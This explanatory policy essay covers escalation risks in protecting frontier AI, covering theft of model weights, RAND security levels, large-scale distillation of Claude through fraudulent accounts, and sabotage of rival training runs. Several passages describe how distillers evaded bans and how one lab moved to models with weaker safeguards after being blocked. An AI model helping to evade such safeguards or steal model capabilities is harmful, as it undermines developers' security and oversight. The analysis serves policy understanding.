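# Escalation risks when states defend frontier AI with offensive cyber operations

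## What are states defending, and what is an offensive cyber operation?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the projects that build them. Governments increasingly treat these models, and the data centres that train and run them, as strategic assets. Some now say they will protect these assets by acting inside rivals' networks as well as by guarding their own. Does that make conflict between rival powers more likely?

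The US cyber strategy of March 2026 calls for securing data centres, training data and AI models, according to the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026). An article of the same name in *EDUCAUSE Review* reports that the strategy also calls for using the government's full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations. "Defending AI" could therefore mean anything from strengthening passwords in the United States to wrecking a data centre abroad, and the danger of conflict varies across that range.

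### Weights, algorithmic secrets and compute

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a file that can be copied. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, explains why that file is worth stealing. Building an equivalent model from scratch takes training data, know-how and an enormous amount of computing. Using a stolen one takes only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which a thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The report cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also avoids the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

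The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty specialists described the theft of model weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk, not just a company's security problem. Many thought that even a rival close behind in AI could gain dangerous capabilities from a stolen model.

Model weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is also hard. But a rival can copy much of what a model does without the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another model's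 outputs. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused China of doing this on a large scale (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes techniques for training a model, improving it after training and running it efficiently. Such methods can substitute for chips. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, and experts at the workshop behind the study worried less about hacking than about people, such as a bribed employee, a researcher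 who talks too freely at a party, or someone reading a screen over a shoulder.

Stolen weights give a rival a working model at once, while a stolen method gives it a better way to build every later model, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained this technique before it was published would have had a way to make any language model far more usable.

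Compute is the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. A thief can copy a chip's design or steal time on someone else's machines, but cannot copy the machines themselves. A hostile state can, however, disable or destroy them, for instance by cutting the power or damaging the cooling.

The owner's loss depends on whether an asset is copied or damaged. A developer whose weights or methods are stolen still has them, but no longer has them to itself. It may not discover the theft for months, and getting a copy back would not restore its exclusive access. An attack on compute leaves the owner with less compute than before, and the owner usually knows it. Weights can be both copied and damaged, since an intruder who can read the file may also be able to delete or alter it.

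### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments often discuss the protection of weights using five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which Nevo and colleagues set out in the RAND study. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a developer should be able to keep out. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, asked experts which of these each class could manage, and used the answers to choose the protective measures for each level.

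| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access |
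| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their ordinary work | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but they differ in the priority the state gives the attack. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-sized operations a year but only a handful of the largest kind, so a developer needs SL5 only if some government wants its weights more than nearly anything else.

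RAND's wording is also more cautious at the higher levels. A system at SL4 "can likely" stop most of the operations in its row, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about these upper levels, with some believing that the SL3 measures would keep out anyone and others that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a great power's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, a government cannot protect its developers' weights by guarding its own networks alone, and reaching into the rival's networks will look more attractive.

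The scale measures only protection against theft of the weights, and RAND deliberately excluded sabotage. A developer could in principle meet SL5 and still lose months of work if someone tampered with its electricity supply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, using the same five types of attacker. They note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and those secrets at level 2.

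### Spying, pre-positioning and attack

Suppose an intruder breaks into the network of a foreign AI data centre, including its cooling controls. If the intruder copies the engineering plans or the model weights and leaves everything running, that is cyber espionage. If the intruder installs a hidden way back to the pump controls and then does nothing, that is pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a rival's systems so as to be able to disrupt them later. If the intruder stops the pumps and the chips overheat, that is an offensive cyber operation, which is an action inside someone else's network, without consent, that aims to disrupt, degrade, corrupt or destroy.

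A state can sometimes pre-position before the data centre exists. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich warn of attackers who tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation.

An intruder may use the same stolen password whatever the purpose, so the defender has to guess at intentions until damage, if any, reveals them. An intrusion that a state makes for its own defence looks to the target like preparation for attack, a problem specialists call the cybersecurity dilemma.

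### What a state might call defence

Suppose hackers working for state B have copied the weights of state A's best model. State A could respond in any of the following ways, listed roughly from mildest to gravest, and could describe each as defending its AI.

1. Spying on the hackers. A's intelligence service enters the hackers' own network, reads their messages and learns which company they plan to rob next. It alters nothing.
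2. Disabling their servers. A wipes the rented machines through which the hackers move stolen files, and a theft in progress stops halfway. The US military's term for disrupting hostile activity at its source is "defend forward", and it belongs to a wider doctrine of continuous contest, persistent engagement.
3. Deleting or corrupting the stolen copy. A finds the weights on a computer in B and erases them, or changes enough of the numbers that the model gives bad answers.
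4. Sabotaging B's own AI project. A plants a fault in the software that trains B's next model, so that months of computing produce something useless.
5. Physical attack. A fires a missile at the substation that powers B's largest data centre.

Spying on the hackers is espionage, and firing the missile is an ordinary act of force. Disabling the servers, corrupting the copy and sabotaging the project are all offensive cyber operations, though a government in B would hardly regard them as equivalent. The label "offensive cyber operation" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an act is, and the act's purpose is a better one.

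### Stopping theft and stopping progress

Some of these operations aim to stop theft, and others aim to stop a rival's progress. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the operation would still make sense if the rival had never stolen anything and never meant to. In that case, wiping the hackers' servers would be pointless, but ruining B's training run would set B back just as much.

The two aims also leave the rival in different positions. If A deletes the stolen weights and does no other damage, B is back where it would have been without the theft. It has lost something it had no right to, and it can keep building its own models. If A sabotages B's AI project, B ends up worse off than if it had never stolen anything, and it has reason to expect more sabotage whenever it gets close to catching up. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter each other from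 seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, is concerned only with a rival's progress.

The line between undoing a theft and attacking a rival's project is fairly clear for stolen weights, because a file is either A's model or it isn't. It is less clear for the other things a rival can take. If B has distilled A's model, B's new system owes part of its ability to A's outputs and the rest to B's own engineers. There is no stolen file to delete, so undoing the theft would mean destroying B's model. Algorithmic secrets are harder still, since nobody can erase an idea from the minds of the people who have learned it. A government that tries to reverse that kind of theft will end up attacking the rival's project, whatever it calls the operation. Even with weights, the line can blur if B keeps them in the data centre where it trains its own models, because a clumsy deletion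 could damage those models too.

B also cannot see A's purpose. It sees a failed machine and must decide whether A was recovering its property or trying to hold B back.

### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The threshold need not be written down or recognized by both sides, so an act that one state considers routine can seem like a serious escalation to another.

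They distinguish escalation by how it comes about:

- Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, either to gain an advantage or to send a message. A ruins B's training run and wants B to take it as a punishment.
- Inadvertent escalation happens when a state means to do what it does but fails to see that the other side will regard it as escalation. A wipes a server that it takes for criminals' equipment, and B's armed forces turn out to depend on it.
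- Accidental escalation happens when someone makes a mistake. A's operators enter the wrong address, or their code spreads from the hackers' machines into a hospital.

Each type of escalation also needs a different remedy. A state can deter deliberate escalation by convincing its rival that it would lose more than it gained. Threats do nothing to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not realise that it is escalating. Each side can reduce that risk by making its thresholds known. To prevent accidental escalation, Morgan and colleagues recommend training, clear rules and firm control over the people who carry out operations.

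Morgan and colleagues are wary of picturing escalation as a ladder, and their doubts apply to the list of A's possible responses. A ladder's rungs have a single order, but real acts are often hard to rank. For example, it is not obvious whether B would rather lose a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars or a small substation that it can repair in a week. A ladder also suggests that escalation is deliberate, because "you cannot fall up a ladder." They prefer the image of a treacherous mountainside, where a climber can slip towards the bottom without deciding to.

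Their study excluded arms races because they usually unfold slowly enough for governments to make considered decisions. Competition to build better AI looks much like an arms race in this respect. Sabotaging a rival's project would change that, because the victim may have to decide within hours what has happened and how to respond.

### Preemption and prevention

States that strike first may be acting preemptively or preventively, and the two terms are easy to confuse. A state strikes preemptively when an enemy attack seems imminent and it would rather strike first than be struck. It strikes preventively when it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if the rival has no present plan to attack. In both cases, the temptation to strike depends on how certain the threat looks and how much the state expects to gain by not waiting. International law has traditionally been more tolerant of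 preemption, which can count as self-defence if the threat is truly imminent, and it generally rejects prevention.

If A had good evidence that B was about to use an AI system to shut down A's power grid, and A disabled that system first, it would be acting preemptively. If A sabotaged a training run because the finished model might give B a decisive advantage in two years, it would be acting preventively. Operations to stop a rival's progress will mostly be preventive, because the harm they are meant to avoid lies in the future and may never come. A would be acting on a forecast of what the model will be able to do and what B will do with it.

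## What has been stolen or attacked so far?

The best-documented losses from frontier AI developers so far involve copying or unauthorised use rather than damage. A hacker read an internal forum, an engineer took trade secrets, a group of outsiders used a restricted model, and Chinese companies trained their own models on the answers of American models. None of these is a confirmed theft of model weights by a state. The clearest case of damage is Iran's physical strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026.

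### Intruders and insiders

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's products and technologies, and stole details of how those technologies were designed. The hacker apparently did not reach training data, algorithms, research results or customer records, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which draws on New York Times reporting. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The breach became public the following year.

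Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, objected that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily. The forum was also a natural place to look for algorithmic secrets, because employees explained their work to one another there in plain words. If a company alone decides whether a break-in matters to national security, its government may never get the chance to respond.

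In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing his employer's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two firms based in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on several counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing.

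Only the dismissed charges tied the theft to a foreign state. In US law, stealing trade secrets becomes economic espionage when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Unless the appeal succeeds, the courts will have found that Ding stole Google's trade secrets, but not that Ding did so for the Chinese government.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies, including Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded. The department said Ding had advertised his experience at Google and claimed that Zhisuan could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. The sanctions also covered MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without naming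 any. By then a case about one employee had become a dispute between two governments, which they conducted through sanctions and press statements.

The third case involved a model that Anthropic had kept off the market. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to about 40 companies so that they could repair their systems before others had a similar model. A handful of people in a private Discord chat group were using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they got access. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members did not use the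 model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 seems to describe the same episode. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and says that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or got into its core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

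The group had gained use of the model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing an account. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China." Lindner inferred this from how easily the group had gained access, and cited no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

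### The distillation dispute

Washington and Beijing have argued most openly about distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which costs much less than developing the same ability from scratch. American companies object when a competitor covertly distils their models on a large scale.

OpenAI has complained of this since early 2025, and Anthropic made its first public accusations in February 2026. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven laboratories in China, as it reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the laboratories used proxy services called "transfer stations". These services opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and other customers' stolen keys.

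Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured. Its operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Distillers most want this reasoning because a model trained on it can improve at many kinds of task. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

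| Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The counts cover periods too different for a fair ranking. Anthropic gave no totals for the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. All the counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But its accounts are detailed, and US agencies have made much the same accusation against five of the seven companies.

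Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as the work of their own models. Anthropic says it therefore received surveillance data on one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Requests relayed by DeepSeek also exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. These users believed they were using a Chinese model, and a security service that discovered they were sending state secrets to an American company could easily mistake this for American espionage.

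Zhipu's campaign comes closest to being a military concern. Its researchers wrote hacking exercises and tried to distil the answers of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's safeguards thwarted this, so Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker.

On 8 September 2026, the US government itself accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation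 was the core of their development strategy.

That last phrase matters most politically, and it is cautious. The agencies said only that the government likely knew what its companies were doing, which does not mean it ordered them to do it. Their case against the companies is firmer, but it contains at least one mistake. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 had been out since January. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it weakens confidence in the evidence behind a public charge against another power's companies.

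NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less from it. The last measure is close to sabotage, because misleading answers may damage a rival's next model. It falls outside the usual definition of an offensive cyber operation because the developer doesn't enter the rival's network, but that may not matter to the rival.

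China rejected the charges the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own efforts (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*). Four of the companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately reply to Chan's questions.

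China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said the accusations had no legal basis. In July it had claimed that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the US agencies had offered no evidence.

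The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not address the complaint about false identities and stolen keys. American officials have not settled how serious the loss is. The three agencies say distillation greatly shortens the time Chinese companies need to build a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Both claims could be true, because a company that learns from its rival's answers can close most of a gap without ever taking the lead.

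Washington has since turned to trade rules, which can seriously set back a rival's AI project without hacking. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced new restrictions while American developers tightened access to their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combination as a threat to tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

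### Why distillation is not theft of weights

A distiller sends questions to a model and uses the answers to train a different model, which it must already have. It must also pay for the training. The original model's weights stay on the developer's machines. The distilled model will resemble the original in the areas that the questions covered, but may be much weaker elsewhere. Someone who steals the weights immediately gets the original model with all its abilities.

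A developer can also prevent distillation by not selling a model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. Withholding a model does not stop someone who can reach its file from stealing it. Even if a developer protected the file to SL5, the top of RAND's scale, distillers could still copy the model's abilities through the accounts the developer sells.

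The wrongdoing also differs. Stealing weights would normally mean breaking into a system or corrupting an employee, whereas distillation means asking questions of a model on general sale. The US agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies that evade regional restrictions and break the terms of use. Paying with a stolen card is an ordinary crime.

Distillation can still be harmful. In its August risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of risky abilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is. Alibaba's total was more than ten thousand times that number. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on Claude's transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking,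 but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. It has also found that a distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely touch those subjects. Distilled models do not inherit the original model's safeguards.

### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran used conventional military force against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon rents its data centres to many kinds of businesses and public bodies, so the strikes are not good evidence that Iran wanted to slow anyone's AI development. They do show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets.

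Victims can usually identify who carried out such a strike far more easily than who committed a theft, which lowers the risk that they retaliate against the wrong state.

### How exposed the developers are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. At that level a developer can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a state. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3.

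Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, since outsiders can miss protections they cannot see, though they can also miss weaknesses. But the objection does not affect the main conclusion, which Anthropic had already conceded in August. In its risk report, the company aims to protect weights from criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

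Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights. One limits how fast data can leave its networks, which would slow a thief copying the weights and give the monitoring team more time to notice. Another requires two people to approve any access to the weights. But Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls in the public version and didn't say which six, as ai.rud.is points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the controls work in practice.

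Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing from different providers, some with weaker security than others, and it says AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. It expects stealing weights to become more attractive by comparison as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make distillation less useful. If that is right, the American crackdown on distillation could push some rivals towards break-ins, which are more serious.

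Non-state groups can also be capable intruders. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model.

Leading AI companies now also have discoveries worth stealing. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by these companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that US authorities do not regard the danger as immediate or widespread. But states already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A rival intelligence service might want such a discovery as much as the model that made it. A mathematical method may also be far smaller than a file of weights, so the limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent its theft.

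According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive material, all of which could slow their research. Rosen wants the US government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should compel the companies to do much more. If only one company took these measures, it would risk falling behind its competitors, which is an argument for Neuberger's approach.

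## Why do some states defend themselves inside rivals' networks?

Stricter security slows AI developers down, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether any amount of it would keep out a great power. Since 2018 the US military has also tried to stop hackers on the machines they work from, an approach it calls "defending forward." This is part of persistent engagement, its doctrine of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to retaliate.

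The theory behind the doctrine, called cyber persistence theory, comes mainly from Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government; Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati; and Emily Goldman, a government strategist.

### The argument from constant contact

The theory starts from the fact that a computer on the internet, unlike an army that stays at home, is always within reach of every hostile intelligence service. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, call this condition constant contact. Networks also keep changing as new software brings new flaws and engineers repair old ones. No defence or break-in tool works for ever, so a state that pauses loses ground.

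Adversaries use this contact to make many small gains, none of which would justify a war. Chinese hackers took data on the F-35 and F-22 fighters, which helps China build its own aircraft and counter American ones. North Korea stole money through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for transfers, and Fischerkeller and Harknett think the money probably helped pay for its nuclear weapons. They argue that such thefts can, over years, shift the balance of power as much as a military defeat might.

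Threats of retaliation have not stopped these thefts. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) reviews 15 years in which successive US strategies relied on deterrence while hostile operations grew more frequent, larger and more sophisticated. Several senators blamed timid execution, but Fischerkeller and Harknett blame the approach itself. Deterrence needs a clear line and a penalty that the other side cannot bear, and the United States offered neither. It kept its lines vague on purpose, partly so that adversaries would not operate just below them, and it promised only to respond at a time and in a manner of its choosing. Fischerkeller and Harknett still want to use deterrence against cyber operations as destructive as an armed attack, where it appears to work.

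They conclude that security comes from holding the initiative. A state that relies on deterrence lets its adversary choose when and where to act. A state that holds the initiative looks for its own weaknesses before others exploit them, and for weaknesses in its adversaries that it can exploit. US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, expects constant pressure to force adversaries to spend more on defending themselves, leaving them less for attacking.

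The historical record supports the criticism of deterrence better than it supports persistent engagement as the remedy. In three of the 15 years Fischerkeller and Harknett cover, Cyber Command was already practising persistent engagement, and hostile operations kept growing. They could fairly reply that national strategy as a whole still centred on deterrence and that one military command cannot hold the initiative for an entire country, but that would leave persistent engagement largely untested.

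Distillation fits the theory well, because a single exchange with Claude is worth almost nothing to a rival, while the 151 million that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are together worth a great deal. The theft of model weights fits less well, because one successful intrusion can hand over the whole model. Holding the initiative matters even more against weight theft, since retaliation can't restore the owner's exclusive access. But a government that expects to lose everything at once has less reason to treat each intrusion as a small move in a long contest, and the theory relies in large part on that attitude to explain why the contest should stay calm.

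### Agreed competition

Fischerkeller and Harknett borrowed an idea from Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, to explain why constant cyber operations need not lead to war. Kahn observed that two sides in a limited fight may both accept limits they never negotiated, because each sees the other holding back. He called this an agreed battle. Fischerkeller and Harknett believe states have settled into an "agreed competition" in cyberspace, in which they pursue their interests vigorously but keep the effects below those of an armed attack.

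Below that ceiling, states compete mainly by affecting more systems, which the theorists call widening, or by using and affecting the systems of more parties, which they call compounding. For example, a hacker who breaks into a small supplier to reach its customer is compounding. Persistent engagement is meant to counter both widening and compounding.

Fischerkeller and Harknett give several reasons why states would stay below the ceiling:

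- A war fought by cyber means would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains.
- A state that suffers an armed attack may lawfully defend itself with aircraft and missiles, so the attacker would lose control over what kind of conflict it was in.
- The main challengers of the United States want to weaken its influence without fighting it. Here they rely on James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist in Washington, who argued that destructive attacks on infrastructure would be too risky for such states and would do little for their aims.

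They also expected rivals to answer the new doctrine with alarming attacks of little strategic importance, to frighten Washington into dropping it, and they urged officials to keep their resolve. This advice is risky because an official in a crisis may not be able to tell an attack meant only to frighten from the start of something worse.

The theory of agreed competition fits frontier AI poorly for two reasons. First, it defines the upper limit of competition by death and physical destruction, and an operation that ruins a training run may cause neither. Cyber Command could regard such an operation as ordinary competition while the victim regarded it as one of the gravest acts short of war. Second, the theory assumes that no state's survival is at stake. A government that believes a rival's next model will leave it permanently weaker may not share that assumption.

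### The doctrine in practice

The best-known example of defending forward is an operation against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election. According to press reports, Cyber Command disrupted the company's work around the November 2018 midterm elections. This made the company less able to interfere for a short period when interference mattered most. The operation was not punishment for 2016, and its success did not depend on persuading Russia to stop interfering.

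Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, judged that the operation had apparently reduced the risk to that election "with no apparent blowback", though they added that Russia might simply improve its methods. The operation was a favourable case for the doctrine because the target was a company that Moscow could disown, the damage was temporary, and the date when the threat would peak was known in advance. A state trying to stop a theft of model weights would usually not know when the threat would peak.

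Hunt-forward missions are milder than operations inside a rival's networks. A foreign government invites a U.S. Cyber Command team into its own networks to look for intruders and weaknesses alongside local staff. The command's *CYBER 101* (2022) describes these missions as strictly defensive. The command publishes some of what the teams find so that software companies can repair the flaws, and an intruder who used the same tools in several countries may lose access in all of them. A country that hosts an American developer's data centre could ask for the same help.

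Cyber Command explains its more aggressive work by comparing it to attacks on ports and runways, which are legitimate targets in a conflict because ships and aircraft operate from them. Persistent engagement therefore includes targeting the infrastructure behind an adversary's cyber operations. A rival could apply the same reasoning to AI data centres. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reporting from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If so, an adversary might regard the machines that run Mythos as legitimate targets.

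### US authority since 2018

Before 2018, US military cyber operations outside war zones usually needed the agreement of several government departments. In September 2018, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, then deputy commander of Cyber Command, told senators that the limits on its authority had caused him "much frustration" six months earlier, according to C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations, but questions remain* (2018).

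Two changes that year loosened the limits. One was National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified order that lets the president delegate defined powers over time-sensitive cyber operations to the secretary of defence. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* says the order allowed the military to start operations without first getting White House approval. Members of Congress waited more than a year to see it. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democratic representative, said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

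The other change was the annual defence authorisation act, which became law in August 2018. Congress classed secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the stricter procedures for covert action. It also authorised Cyber Command to act against systematic campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* recounts that legislators were rebuking the administration for its "passivity".

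The act left the military subject to oversight by Congress. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* now requires the defence secretary to brief Congress every quarter. He must also tell the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates such powers to him, and when he approves a plan for using them, with a list of the countries where the military may act. Congress therefore has a fair chance of knowing what the military is doing, but the target state and the American public mostly do not.

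### What the texts say about AI

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published in March 2026, covers both offensive operations and AI but does not connect them closely. In the first part, the administration promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and to erode their capabilities. It promises to secure the "AI technology stack", including data centres, only in the fifth part.

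| Text | What it provides for | Words about AI assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber provisions of the defence authorisation act, August 2018 | Military cyber operations against foreign powers, including secret ones | None |
| NSPM-13, 2018 | Delegation of some cyber operations to the defence secretary | Unknown, because the order is classified |
| Cyber strategy, March 2026 | Offensive and defensive operations against adversaries in general | Promises to secure "the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI" |
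| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Faster military and intelligence use of AI, and protection against theft | Tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as press accounts summarise it |
| Memorandum on private firms, August 2026 | Hacking of foreign criminal groups by companies under federal control | None |

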